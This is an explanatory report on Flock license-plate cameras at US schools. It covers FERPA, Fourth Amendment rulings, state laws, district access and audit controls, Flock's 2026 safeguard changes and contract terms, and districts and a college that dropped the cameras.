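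A record of a mother's SUV is about the mother, whom FERPA doesn't protect as such. It becomes a record about her daughter only when the school connects the two, as a residency check does and as the planned link between Flock's cameras and Raptor's dismissal software would do every afternoon. Once a district puts the result of a residency check in a child's enrollment file, that copy is very likely an education record. It is less clear whether an officer's own notes on the check are also education records. Checking enrollment is an administrative task, so the notes would not qualify for FERPA's exception for law enforcement records, but they might if the officer was investigating a false address as a possible crime.

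FERPA doesn't cover records from a city police camera, even if the camera points at the school gate, because the school doesn't maintain the records and the city isn't acting for the school. If police send the school a picture and the school uses it to suspend a student, the school's copy becomes an education record while the original stays a police record.

A parent who thinks a school has broken the law can complain to the Department of Education but can't sue under FERPA, as the Supreme Court held in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002). The department can cut off a school's federal money but is not known to have ever done so.

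### Why one sighting is not a search

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, including police and public schools. Police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime, and a judge can issue one only on probable cause. The dispute over plate readers is mostly about whether looking up a car's past sightings counts as a "search". If it doesn't, the Fourth Amendment doesn't require a warrant or even suspicion.

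Police conduct a search when they intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers used a radio beeper to help follow a car, and the Supreme Court held that people driving on public roads have no such expectation about their movements from place to place. The law also requires drivers to display their plates. A single photograph of a plate on a public road is therefore generally not a search, and even people who have sued over the cameras accept this.

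*Knotts* left open how the law would treat "dragnet type" surveillance if police could someday carry it out. The Court came closer to an answer in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained a suspect's phone-location records without a warrant. The records contained 12,898 locations, an average of 101 a day. The Court held that this was a search, because people reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements".

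Two of the Court's reasons apply well to plate readers. Phone companies record everyone's movements, not just those of suspects, and police can look up where a person went before becoming a suspect. Another reason applies poorly, because a phone goes with its owner into homes and doctors' offices, while a plate reader records only a car, and only when it passes. The Court also wrote that it was not questioning ordinary security cameras.

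### How many cameras are too many?

In *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020), the highest court in Massachusetts considered whether police had conducted a search when they used four plate readers on the two bridges to Cape Cod to follow a suspected drug dealer's trips. The court ruled that they had not, because cameras at two places revealed little about his life. But it wrote that using enough cameras in enough places would be a search. It also warned that a camera near a sensitive place, such as a home or a house of worship, reveals more than one on a highway.

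Norfolk, Virginia, has 176 Flock cameras in its 66 square miles. Two drivers, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, sued the city in 2024 with the help of the Institute for Justice. In *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, Judge Mark Davis of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ruled for the city on January 27, 2026.

The drivers argued that the network of cameras and its database of stored pictures together let police reconstruct people's lives, though they did not object to any single photograph. In four and a half months, the cameras had photographed Schmidt's car about 475 times and Arrington's about 325 times. Police could fill in the gaps between those sightings with doorbell videos, interviews and other evidence. The city replied that its cameras show a car at a few fixed points and never follow it.

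Davis agreed with the city. The 176 cameras stand in only 75 clusters, so most of Norfolk's roads have none. The two cars were among the 5 percent recorded most often, yet in a typical 21-day period the system made two or three full plate matches a day for each. On days with more than one match, the sightings were usually miles apart, with a gap of 45 to 50 minutes. Davis reasoned that the more work police must do with other evidence to fill the gaps, the less the cameras themselves are tracking anyone.

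He found that surveillance by plate readers in Norfolk had not yet become too intrusive, but wrote that the constitutional answer might change in a city that had a reader at one street corner "and the next, and the next". He also found that the drivers could sue over being photographed even though police had never looked up their plates. That finding would help a parent who wanted to challenge a school's cameras.

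The ruling is less useful for judging the national lookup, because Davis considered only the system in Norfolk, whose police share their records only within Virginia.

The drivers appealed to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states. Soyfer and Frommer (2026) filed the *Opening Brief of Appellants* in April. The ACLU and EFF support the drivers, arguing that the cameras gather sensitive location data about people not suspected of a crime (ACLU, *Schmidt v. Norfolk*). The Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* also urges the judges to treat the program as a search, which would subject it to constitutional limits without necessarily ending it.

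Flock makes much the same case as the city. Its *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* (2025) describes the company's records as still images from fixed locations "rather than an always-on dossier of anyone's movements".

### The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling and the split that followed

Five months after the Norfolk decision, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), by six votes to three, that police had conducted a search when they obtained two hours of a bank robbery suspect's location history from Google. The history recorded his phone's position about every two minutes. The government had argued that two hours was too little to count as a search. Justice Elena Kagan replied for the majority that Fourth Amendment protection applies even before an intrusion "goes too far".

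Opponents of plate readers welcomed the decision, though both sides can quote it. Robert Frommer, one of the lawyers in the Norfolk appeal, said that its reasoning fits the cameras "to a T" (Smalley, 2026, *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence decision*). That reasoning does undercut the idea that a few sightings can't matter. But Kagan was writing about police who choose a few hours from a database that covers almost everywhere a person goes, and Davis had found that Norfolk's does not. Kagan also set *Knotts* aside partly because the police in that case had watched a car only on public roads, where most plate readers also record cars.

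The first big win for the cameras' opponents came on October 1, 2026, in *United States v. Kyle*. Freddie Alaniz, a sheriff's deputy in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, had looked up Melisa Kyle's car in two plate-reader databases and found more than 50 sightings across several states in about a month. According to Judge Sara Hill, his only basis for the lookup was the car's California plate. He entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons. He later searched the car and found a large quantity of methamphetamine.

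Hill ruled that searching the database without a warrant was unconstitutional and excluded the drugs from evidence. She accepted that plate readers reveal less than phones do, but objected that police can passively record everyone's whereabouts over a long period and then use the records "for any purpose whenever convenient".

*Oklahoma Federal Court Finds Warrantless ALPR Search Violated the Fourth Amendment* (MacLean and Zwillinger, 2026) cautions that a court could rule differently on a search covering fewer days or places. Hill also found that the deputy had unlawfully prolonged the traffic stop, which alone might have been enough to exclude the drugs as evidence. Other courts don't have to follow her ruling, and Flock expects a higher court to overturn it.

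In late November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama declined to follow it, calling Hill's reasoning unpersuasive. As Sanders (2026) reports in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*, a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex had asked Lewis to exclude plate-reader evidence. Lewis described a Flock record as a "snapshot" of a car at one moment and said he had to judge the system as it is and not as it might become.

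The number of sightings doesn't explain why judges disagree:

| Case | What police used | Locations recorded | A search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Carpenter* (2018) | A phone company's records | About 101 a day | Yes |
| *Chatrie* (2026) | Google's location history | About 720 a day | Yes |
| *Schmidt* (2026) | One city's plate readers | 2 to 3 a day | No |
| *Kyle* (2026) | Plate readers in several states | More than 50 in a month | Yes |

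Kyle's car averaged fewer than two sightings a day, no more than the Norfolk drivers' cars. But her records covered several states, and an officer had looked them up with almost no reason to. Those differences would matter if someone challenged a national lookup that included a school.

It is too early to call Hill's ruling a trend, because the great majority of decisions still go the other way, as Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma* (2026) shows. The day after Hill ruled, a California judge dismissed a lawsuit claiming that San Jose's cameras violate the state constitution. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, argues that recent federal and state cases nevertheless point toward the cameras being unconstitutional. Some of the judges who sided with police found the question hard. In *United States v. Sturdivant*, Judge J. Philip Calabrese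 of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio called it "close and difficult".

Appeals courts may soon give clearer answers. Two appeals besides the Norfolk case were pending in October 2026. One concerns the Illinois State Police, whose 400-plus readers recorded 215 million images in May 2024 and produced 1.4 million matches with flagged plates, according to Shaw Local's *Plate reader dashboard remains a useful tool as controversy swirls* (2025). More than 99 percent of the images matched nothing, and the drivers who sued object to this kind of mass collection. Judge Martha Pacold dismissed their case in 2025 but acknowledged that better technology could change the answer, according to NPR Illinois' *Lawsuit challenging Illinois State Police use of license plate readers dismissed* (2025).

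The other case, *United States v. Brownlee*, matters most to the Texas schools whose cameras police around the country have searched, because it is before the Fifth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal trial courts in Texas. *Convicted NTX burglar argues Flock camera use violated constitutional rights* (Jones, 2026) appears to describe the same appeal, brought by a man convicted in connection with five armed robberies in North Texas who objects to how police used Flock to track him.

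### Do school grounds change the analysis?

None of these cases involved a school's camera, so we have to rely on more general rules. A school driveway isn't quite a public road, but hundreds of parents, teachers and bus drivers can see the cars in it. A judge would very probably treat a single photograph taken there like one taken on the street.

Davis wrote in a footnote that police may lawfully put a camera on a pole near a church or school, even though it can identify everyone who probably attends. Learning that one fact about a person is different from learning nearly all of their movements. This distinction makes it hard to argue that a camera at a school gate is unconstitutional by itself.

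Parents have a better argument under the Massachusetts ruling. If a camera near a house of worship is more revealing than one on a highway, a camera outside a school could be too. Parents also have little chance of avoiding it, because the law requires their children to attend school and many parents have to drive them there.

A mother who drives her son to and from school makes about 40 trips to the gate in 30 days. With one camera at the entrance and another at the exit, the school would have about 80 sightings of her SUV, more than the deputy found of Kyle's car. Because they would all come from one place, they would reveal her routine on school days but not where else she goes. The constitutional argument becomes stronger when an officer runs a national lookup, which combines those sightings with others from around the country.

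Schools also have more freedom than police when they search students. In *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985), the Supreme Court held that school officials may search a student without a warrant or probable cause if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that the student has broken the law or a school rule. A school could try to use this rule to justify looking up a student's car on its own cameras. The rule seems much less likely to cover a search for a father's car across 5,800 networks, or a search by police in another state.

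### What state laws add

Since most courts don't require a warrant, state legislatures set most of the practical limits. They vary enormously:

| State | How long police may keep an ordinary sighting | Sharing with police in other states | Warrant to search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | 3 minutes | Almost nothing left to share | No |
| Virginia | 21 days | Not allowed | No, but police need one of a few listed purposes |
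| Illinois | No general limit | Allowed if they promise not to use it for certain purposes | No |
| Texas | No general limit | No general limit | No |

New Hampshire's law allows little more than the instant hot-list check that Stanley of the ACLU considered low-risk.

Virginia's law, in force since July 2025, also requires audits and limits what police may search for. Police must have a reasonable suspicion that someone has committed a crime, be looking for a missing or endangered person, or have an alert from certain hot lists. Davis treated the law as some evidence that the public accepts the cameras within those limits, but said judges must still check whether the limits are constitutional. The rules are written for law-enforcement agencies, so they would presumably bind a school district's own police, but perhaps not a principal who runs the cameras.

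In Illinois, owners of plate readers may not share records to help another state enforce its abortion restrictions or to help investigate people because of their immigration status. Before Illinois police share records with an agency in another state, that agency must promise in writing not to use them for those purposes. The law covers any "person or entity" that owns or operates a reader, which is broad enough to include a school district.

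Rules about the purpose of a search are hard to enforce because police can't easily check another agency's purpose before each search, particularly when the search is automatic. In May 2025, a Texas sheriff's office searched cameras nationwide, including some in Illinois, for a woman who officers said had given herself an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared she would bleed to death and he was concerned only for her safety. The next month, Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias accused police in Mount Prospect, near Chicago, of improperly sharing plate-reader records.

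Illinois also exempts plate-reader records from public-records requests. The Illinois Attorney General (2024) discussed that exemption in a letter about a man who had asked the state police for records about his own vehicle. A parent there could struggle to learn what a camera has recorded about their car. If a school camera's records of the car were education records, FERPA would give the parent a right to see them, and the school could not destroy them while the parent's request was pending.

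Texas has no general law on how long police may keep sightings or who they may share them with. Its legislature held no regular session in 2026, and the next one begins in January 2027.

State statutes can also keep plate-reader evidence out of a criminal case without any constitutional ruling. KGOU's *Oklahoma lawmaker warns against AI license plate tech helping criminals* (2024) describes an Oklahoma county judge who refused to admit such evidence, citing state privacy statutes and a 2016 law meant to reduce the number of uninsured drivers.

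None of the plate-reader laws in the table appears to single out schools, but a 2026 Washington State law, already in force, restricts the cameras near schools. Texas has no such rule, but a 2017 immigration law there, SB 4, bars cities and counties from adopting policies that limit immigration enforcement and exempts school districts and their police. A Texas school board may therefore be free to refuse immigration searches of its cameras even where the city police are not.

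## What can a district do to limit access, and does it work?

A district can limit access most reliably by sharing its cameras with fewer agencies. Most of its other controls depend on officers giving honest reasons for their searches, or on somebody checking those reasons.

The 74 found a block on immigration searches in Alvin's settings, but the block did very little. It apparently applied only to the district's own officers, who had shown no interest in such searches, and not to the outside agencies that ran 620 of them.

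### Choosing who can search

Leaving the national lookup would have kept out most of those agencies. Police in Flagstaff, Arizona, left both the national and the statewide lookup in late 2025, according to Michigan Public.

Mill Valley, California, offers some evidence that limiting access works. California bars its police from sharing plate records with federal agencies, so The Ark, a local newspaper, checked the search logs of several towns in the area for searches whose stated reasons mentioned those agencies. In October 2025, eight agencies ran 1,013 such searches on Mill Valley's cameras. In November, the town reduced access from hundreds of agencies to six, and the newspaper found no such searches that month or in December. Some could have gone unnoticed under vaguer reasons, but the town can monitor six agencies much more easily.

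Turning off nationwide sharing may not be enough. Officials in Pflugerville, near Austin, had told residents it was off. Hoodline's *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface* (2026) reports that a resident's records request then showed 459 outside agencies had run nearly 1.6 million searches of the city's cameras in six months, while its own police ran 5,078. The officials may have been right about the national lookup, since 459 is far fewer than the 3,100 agencies in Alvin's log. But only 83 agencies had formal data-sharing agreements with Pflugerville's police, according to KEDT (2026), so the city had let in many more than it was keeping track of.

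These lists also tend to grow. Tiburon, next to Mill Valley, removed several agencies over suspect searches in early 2026, but it was adding others faster, and the number with access rose from 132 in July 2025 to 199 in March 2026.

A setting can also be on without the customer knowing. In Mountain View, California, the statewide lookup had been on for 29 of 30 cameras since their installation, and more than 250 agencies ran about 600,000 unauthorized searches over more than a year. *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026), from the board that oversees Berkeley's police, says Flock had "silently enabled" the lookup, along with a nationwide setting that gave federal agencies access. The board wants Flock to get Berkeley's written consent before turning on any feature that affects sharing. A school district could ask for the same clause and have someone check the sharing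 page once a month.

Even a short list of approved agencies fails to limit access if one of them runs searches for others. In September 2025, police in Beverly Hills searched 18,000 cameras because a federal Drug Enforcement Administration agent phoned and asked them to. A district therefore needs to know whether the departments on its list run searches for other agencies.

### Blocking searches by reason

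Flock's software can reject a search based on the reason an officer enters. In *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety*, Colwell assured California customers that a search with a blocked keyword would not query their data or return any. That is true of the rejected search, but The Ark found that the officer can immediately run it again under a different reason.

When Flock began blocking certain terms in June 2025, officers learned to type "investigation" or even "hehehe" instead, according to the ACLU (2026). Flock later replaced the text box with a menu of offenses, which the ACLU says merely gave officers a list of acceptable answers.

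A filter stops honest officers who don't know the district's policy, and there may be many of them. But it can also hide the searches it fails to stop. An officer who typed "ICE" as the reason for a search in 2025 left a record that a reporter could find. If the software now rejects that word and the officer picks "stolen vehicle" instead, the district's log will show no immigration searches even if they continue.

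If Alvin had applied its block to outside agencies, all 620 searches would presumably have failed on the first attempt, but no one knows how many officers would have tried again.

### How long to keep records, and who gets an account

Shortening the retention period protects people even from officers who lie, because nobody can look up where a mother's SUV was three weeks ago if Flock deleted the record after one week. A shorter period doesn't prevent searches in the first few days, alerts, or the use of copies that someone has already saved.

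For a school, the main problem with keeping license-plate records for only seven days arises during vacations. If burglars break in on the second day of a two-week winter break and nobody notices until classes resume, the system will have already deleted the sightings. Having a custodian walk through the buildings once a week would mostly solve this.

Limiting accounts means fewer people can misuse the cameras or make a careless change. In Round Rock, another city near Austin, the police chief recently cut the number of employees who can enter data. Eric Atstupenas, general counsel of the Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association, recommends giving individual accounts only to trained staff and closing them when those staff leave, according to Security Management's *Clocking Flock*. A district should be especially careful about who can approve access for outside agencies. In Huffman, an administrative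 assistant gave the Border Patrol access, which a rule requiring the superintendent's signature might have prevented.

Limiting who has an account doesn't prevent misuse by authorized users. Fortune (2026) describes a Florida officer who ran more than 700 unauthorized searches for his estranged wife's car between September 2024 and June 2026. The system logged his searches for nearly two years before he was arrested.

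### Reading the audit log

Alvin's log for about a month has more than 733,000 entries. At ten seconds an entry, reading them would take about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for one person. The district would need about 12 full-time reviewers to keep up.

A computer can do some of this in seconds. Searching the log for "immigration" and a few related terms would find the 620 searches that The 74 counted, because the officers had labeled them openly. But a keyword search misses entries that don't contain the keywords. Tiburon's police used a list of federal agencies to check 1.22 million outside searches from the second half of 2025. The Ark found 16,029 potentially illegal ones and calculated that the department's keywords would have missed nearly 97 percent of them. The department also overlooked 18 agencies whose entries did contain its keywords.

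The newspaper's count is broad. It includes searches on behalf of regional task forces with federal members, and some of those searches may have concerned ordinary local crimes. Two agencies accounted for 96 percent of the total. Still, neither a small police department nor a school district could be expected to know every such task force in California.

A district can also read a random sample of its log. The table shows the chance that a sample of Alvin's log would include at least one of the 620 immigration searches.

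| Entries read per month | Time needed | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | under a minute | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 57% |
| 3,500 | 9.7 hours | 95% |

Tiburon's policy calls for checking "at least five" outside searches a month. At five a month, a reviewer in Alvin would find an immigration search about once every 20 years.

Sampling is more useful for checking whether the stated reasons are true, which a keyword search can't do. Atstupenas recommends that supervisors compare the reasons with case records. In Tiburon, a sergeant ran 12 searches around 3 a.m. one night in February 2026, citing a stolen vehicle, but The Ark found no report of a stolen car in the area in the previous ten months. There may be an innocent explanation, but the entries would have looked normal to anyone who read only the log.

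A district could pick 50 outside searches a month and ask the agency that ran each one which case it was for. If one search in ten had a false reason, the sample would almost certainly include at least one, but if only one in 100 did, the sample would include none about 60 percent of the time. The check would also depend on the agencies answering. Tiburon wrote to 21 of them about suspect searches and had no record of any reply.

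Flock's Audit Assistance software also flags repeated searches for one plate and bursts of searches in the middle of the night. But a district can't easily look for such patterns among outside users, because Flock has removed plate numbers and officers' names from the logs that show other agencies' searches. If a deputy in another state looked up the same teacher's plate 200 times, the district's log wouldn't show that the searches were for one car. Only the deputy's own agency or Flock could readily see that.

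A district can make its search log easier to review by sharing its cameras with fewer agencies. Pflugerville's police ran about 850 searches a month on their own cameras. If a district shared only with one department of that size, one person could read every entry for the month in under two and a half hours.

### What Flock changed in August 2026

On August 13, 2026, about a week after The Washington Post reported on officers who had used the cameras to stalk people, Flock announced new safeguards. Langley, the chief executive, described most of them in terms of cities and police departments and did not mention schools.

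| Change | Status | What it means for schools |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-day retention | Recommended, and the default for new police customers | Districts with existing contracts keep their current period unless they change it |
| Evidence Mode, which preserves records for an active case | Optional, and free with seven-day retention | Mainly useful to districts with their own police |
| Offense filtering, which limits outside searches to chosen crimes | Optional | A district would have to turn it on, if Flock offers it to schools |
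| Audit Assistance | Mandatory for police customers by the end of 2026 | Should cover school police, but perhaps not cameras run by a school's office |
| Automatic lockout after abnormal searches | Promised, with no date | Probably the same |
| A case code for every police search | Mandatory by the end of 2026 | Should cover outside police who search a school's cameras |
| Multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login | Mandatory since early August | Covers everyone who logs in |

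The introduction to Langley's post says misuse detection will be mandatory "for every customer", but the body says "all law enforcement customers". A district whose vice principal runs the cameras should ask Flock whether the requirement covers it. The lockout is also uncertain. *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), a reprint of The Post's report, says Flock was still considering it.

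Langley told The Post that Flock had left the safeguards optional because he expected local officials to require them, "and they haven't". About a third of Flock's police customers had turned on Audit Assistance by then. Langley also argued that many abusive officers were caught because of Flock's logs. According to EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026), he told the BBC that he agreed with the ACLU and EFF that police should need a case number.

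The ACLU called the shorter retention period a possible "step in the right direction", though it recommends 48 hours. Its main worry is Evidence Mode. The change helps if detectives preserve only the records they need for a case, but if every search automatically preserves whatever it finds, Flock could keep records of many innocent drivers for longer than before. Langley describes detectives preserving "specific ALPR data", which sounds more like preserving only selected records.

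EFF considers the change to retention the most important because Flock has sometimes charged for longer storage, so some customers may stay at seven days to save money. Customers can choose to store data for up to a year if an elected official or governing body approves.

Langley defended the new period by saying that over 90 percent of searches without a full plate take place within a week. That supports seven days for a school trying to identify a red pickup after a break-in. It says nothing about the national lookup, which requires a full plate. (The ACLU quotes another Flock statement that applies the figure to all searches.)

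Case codes seem to be a better check than the stated reasons that officers had evaded before, because a supervisor can look up a case number but can't look up "investigation". The ACLU nevertheless dismissed the codes as more of the same. An officer can still enter the number of an unrelated case, or skip the code in an emergency, which flags the search for review. Codes also don't prevent searches for purposes the department approves of. School police who check where families live could open a case for each family.

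Whether flagging works depends on who reviews the flags. In some towns the administrator who receives them is the police chief, and chiefs have been among those accused of misuse. A small school police force could easily have the same problem, so the flags should also go to someone outside the force.

Others doubt that a company should be setting these rules. Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project welcomed the changes but said the law should require them. Robert Frommer, one of the lawyers in the Norfolk case, called the changes "window dressing" because police would still decide whom to search for without a judge's approval (Rankin and Lauer, 2026, *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*). Chuck Wexler, who runs the Police Executive Research Forum, a think tank, expected more from departments' own policies than from Flock.

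Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of the changes, and in early December the deadlines for the mandatory ones had not yet passed. The evidence so far comes from the voluntary version of Audit Assistance, which uncovered the searches behind the Savannah firings, according to *Flock tightens safeguards as surveillance questions grow* (Watford, 2026). The tool can therefore catch officers who misuse the system, but the ACLU points out that no one knows how many do, so it could be catching 95 percent of them or 5 percent. Flock won't disclose what the software counts as abnormal because it says this would help people avoid detection, so outsiders can't easily test the tool.

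### Data security

None of these settings helps if someone gets in without permission. According to SimeonOnSecurity, a personal blog, outside researchers have reported dozens of weaknesses in Flock's devices, including 51 findings in one white paper. Berkeley's board also cites researchers who discovered in January 2026 that 67 of the company's cameras were streaming online with no password. A researcher had also found that anyone could query the company's device records.

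In October 2025, Senator Ron Wyden objected to federal access that Flock itself had granted. He wrote that the company had "deceived its law enforcement customers" by assuring them that it gave the Department of Homeland Security no access. Flock had confirmed to his office that the Secret Service and the Naval Criminal Investigative Service also had access during its federal trials.

In a dated list of replies, Flock Safety has called claims that it was hacked "false and/or misleading." It also hired Bishop Fox, a security firm, to try to break into its cameras, apps and cloud storage in early 2026. Flock's head of security, Castaldo (2026), reports in *Flock Security Testing 2026* that the testers found 36 problems and that Flock had fixed 24 by September, including all nine rated critical or high. Castaldo also says that a weakness in older cameras exposed only the few images stored on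 a stolen device, not those in the cloud.

The summary lists only 28 findings by severity and doesn't explain the other eight. Customers can download the full report, and a district should do so. A district can't repair the cameras itself, because Flock owns them and installs the updates.

### Who owns the records, and what happens when service stops

Under Flock's contracts, the customer owns the data, but Flock has rights to use it. Those rights depend on which version of the contract a district signed.

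In February 2026, Flock added to its standard terms a "perpetual" right to use customers' data to support and improve its services, and removed a sentence promising not to sell that data. Stanley warned that the company could keep using drivers' data after a customer had left. Flock replied in *Flock Provides Terms & Conditions Update to Make Definitions Simpler* (2026) that the deleted sentence was redundant and that perpetual licenses are standard in the software industry, because companies keep improving their products after a contract ends.

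Flock restored the promise that August. *Building on Trust* (Haley, 2026) says the new terms also clarify when the company must delete data after a contract ends. They remove a clause that let Flock give a government agency confidential information to prevent imminent harm, so the customer now makes that decision. But the new terms apply only to customers whose agreements refer to the online terms. A district that negotiated its own contract keeps the old wording until it negotiates again.

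A draft of Flock Safety's *Master Services Agreement* for an unnamed public customer in Texas shows what such negotiations can achieve. It lets the customer leave with 30 days' notice if it has no funding for the cameras, and it requires Flock to return or destroy the customer's nonpublic data when the contract ends. The customer's staff tried to strike out the limit on Flock's liability, which in most cases is the previous 12 months' fees, but the company put it back. For a district with eight cameras at $3,000 each a year, the limit would be $24,000 regardless of how many families a leak affected.

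The draft also gives Flock a perpetual right to use "anonymized" data, including to train its software. It strictly defines this as data that can no longer identify anyone, even indirectly. Berkeley's board, which found a similar license in its city's contract, doubts that records with a time and place can realistically meet that standard. Even without its plate, a blue SUV with a roof rack that arrives at a school gate at 2:50 every school day might not be hard to recognize.

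Another clause lets Flock disclose footage to police or others if it has a "good faith belief" that doing so is reasonably necessary, for example in an emergency. Similar wording led Hillsborough, North Carolina, to end its contract in 2025. A district with an older agreement should check for this clause, because the August changes may not have removed it.

After service stops, the remaining sightings should expire within the retention period if Flock keeps deleting them on schedule. Copies that other police departments saved will survive, and the anonymized data may too. Berkeley's board wants Flock to delete that data as well and certify the deletion in writing. A district should also check that the cameras are off. Berkeley's board reports that Flock reactivated a camera in Eugene, Oregon, that the police had ordered shut down, and that the department found out from a member of the public.

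## What happened when districts, colleges and students objected?

In nearly every school dispute that reached the news in 2026, the school stopped using the cameras, sometimes within days. These cases probably overstate how often objections succeed, because school boards that quietly renew their contracts rarely make the news. More than 100 school districts had bought Flock cameras, and only a handful have publicly given them up.

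### Clark County, Nevada

Clark County's school board never authorized the use of Flock, according to the ACLU of Nevada's *ACLUNV Urges CCSD Trustees to Agendize Flock Surveillance Use* (2026). The district's police had access from at least August 21, 2024, through an agreement with the Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Foundation. The public found out in August 2026, when a social media creator raised the possibility in a video and Aldrete then confirmed it.

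The police had also spent much of 2025 discussing a purchase. In February they heard from a Flock representative, a former Las Vegas police employee, who wrote because an earlier agreement had run out. The company later suggested two grants that might cover the cost, one for anti-terrorism and emergency preparedness and one from the Justice Department for school security. It offered a "school safety package" of two plate readers and a motorized camera, and a trailer with cameras and flashing lights for about $25,000 a year. The commander of the investigations bureau sent around a quote for 40 plate readers and 20 other cameras. The 40 readers would have cost $120,000 a year at the $3,000 each that Cleveland's schools paid, but the district didn't buy any.

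The police may not have had access the whole time. KTNV's *CCSD police pausing use of Flock surveillance cameras* cites a district statement that the police had used Flock since August 2024. But in one of the emails, the commander complained that they had "lost access due to the timeframe" and so couldn't use it for an arrest. Since they ran about 70 searches in 2025, their access probably lapsed for a while and then came back.

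The department's memo limiting searches took effect on August 24, the day The Nevada Independent filed a records request about the agreement. The timing may be a coincidence, because a new police chief, Jeff Clark, was reviewing all of the department's procedures. On August 26, a day after the newspaper published its story, Clark paused the use of Flock until he finished his review. Adam Johnson, a school board member, said he hadn't personally heard from any parents or school staff about it, according to The Nevada Independent's *Clark County School District to pause use of Flock cameras*.

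The ACLU of Nevada objected most forcefully. Its director, Athar Haseebullah, brought up a 2023 incident in which a district officer pushed a Black student to the ground and knelt on his back after the student filmed the officer detaining someone else. According to Aldrete, the same officer commanded the investigations bureau and repeatedly pushed for the deal with Flock. On September 23 Haseebullah wrote to the school board that the police and their new chief could not settle the matter through an internal review. He asked the board to put the matter on an agenda and hear from the public before the police used Flock "or other ALPR systems" again.

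About two weeks later, the police announced that they would not pursue a contract with Flock, as Hernandez (2026) reports in *Clark County school police say it won't pursue contract with Flock*. The decision clearly rules out buying cameras for now, but it may not end the police's access to other agencies' cameras, which they had been searching for free without a contract. Hernandez does describe their use of the cameras as "previous", which suggests it has ended. But the police made the decision themselves, so a later chief could presumably reverse it. A state legislator plans to introduce a bill to ban the technology in the 2027 session, with the backing of the ACLU of Nevada.

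### Cleveland

Cleveland's school board approved its cameras in 2023, with a state grant of nearly $1.3 million covering installation and two years of service. After that the district had to pay the $603,000 a year itself, about $500 more per camera than the city was paying Flock for its own, according to Signal Cleveland's *CMSD faces questions about its 201 Flock license plate readers*.

Flock NO CLE, a group of residents already campaigning against the city's cameras, asked the district to remove its own cameras before the 2026–27 school year. The group worried about immigration searches, but it also objected to the cost while the district was laying off teachers and closing buildings. The $603,000 would pay for perhaps six teachers, at around $100,000 each in salary and benefits. Some of the cameras were at schools about to close. The group also wrote in its letter that no independent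 research supported Flock's claims about reducing crime. That was too sweeping, given the studies of car theft, though none covered schools.

Lamont Dodson, the district's safety chief, asked the board and the district's chief executive to renew the contract. According to Government Technology, he said the cameras had helped police with car break-ins, street takeovers in school parking lots and sex offenders who came onto school property illegally. He wanted to keep the cameras at closed schools too, so the district could watch the empty buildings. Bryn Adams, a spokesperson for the residents, replied that documenting crime doesn't stop it.

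Residents knew about the cameras, but Dodson had told them that only Cleveland's police could search the camera data. After residents raised concerns, an audit found that outside agencies had run 130,000 searches, Wild reported on October 14. Twelve days later, the district announced that it would not extend the contract and had told Flock to suspend the cameras, according to Cedar News' *Cleveland, Ohio Metropolitan School District ends contract with Flock Safety* (2026).

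In its statement, the district said only that it had decided "after careful consideration". Morris (2026), in *Activists cheer Cleveland schools decision not to extend Flock camera contract*, connects the decision to pressure from activists. The timing suggests the audit mattered a great deal, but the district also had an obvious financial reason to stop. If Flock switched off the cameras on the day of the announcement and kept sightings for the usual 30 days, it deleted the last of them on November 25.

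The district had 201 Flock plate readers and the city had 100, which the city kept. In July the city council voted 9 to 6 to extend the city's Flock contract for six months with extra privacy protections, according to WYSU's *Cleveland extends Flock contract 6 months, promises guardrails* (2026). Most members from the East Side voted yes and most from the West Side voted no. Parents who drive to school in Cleveland may therefore still pass the city's Flock cameras, but not the district's.

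### Worthington, Olentangy and Aurora

Two districts near Columbus, Ohio, left Flock before Cleveland did. *Worthington and Olentangy school districts cancel their Flock contracts* (Geniusz, 2026) reports that Worthington canceled because it feared losing the public's trust, and that Olentangy ended its contract quietly over the summer. Other districts may have left quietly too, so the actual number of departures is probably higher than the known number.

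Flock cameras at schools in Aurora, Colorado, were turned off in the fall of 2026 after the city council discussed them over a weekend, and they are due to be removed, according to CBS News' *Flock cameras at Aurora schools turned off, scheduled for removal*. The council's involvement suggests that the cameras belonged to the city and not to a school district. If so, parents who objected would have needed to complain to the city rather than the school board.

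### Elgin Community College

Elgin Community College, in the far western suburbs of Chicago, hired Flock in April 2025 to install six cameras. The college's president, Peggy Heinrich, expected them to make students safer. According to Philip's *Elgin Community College Told Flock to Remove Its Cameras. Flock Refused*, she began to doubt this after news reports that Customs and Border Protection had obtained Illinois camera records through Flock. Then, in September 2025, ICE detained a student in a campus parking lot.

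More than half of the college's students identify as Latino. Heinrich said that enrollment dipped and that students were afraid to come to class. The college's concern didn't depend on whether a camera had helped ICE find the detained student, because some people will stay home if they believe, rightly or not, that immigration agents get data from a camera at the entrance.

The college asked Flock to remove the cameras, and Flock refused. Staff then covered them with trash bags and zip ties. ClawBeat's *A college told Flock to remove its cameras. The company refused* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report by the news site Open Campus, adds that the college had offered to pay for the rest of the contract. It also says people in unmarked vehicles, presumably from Flock, kept taking the bags off until the contract expired. The cameras have since come down.

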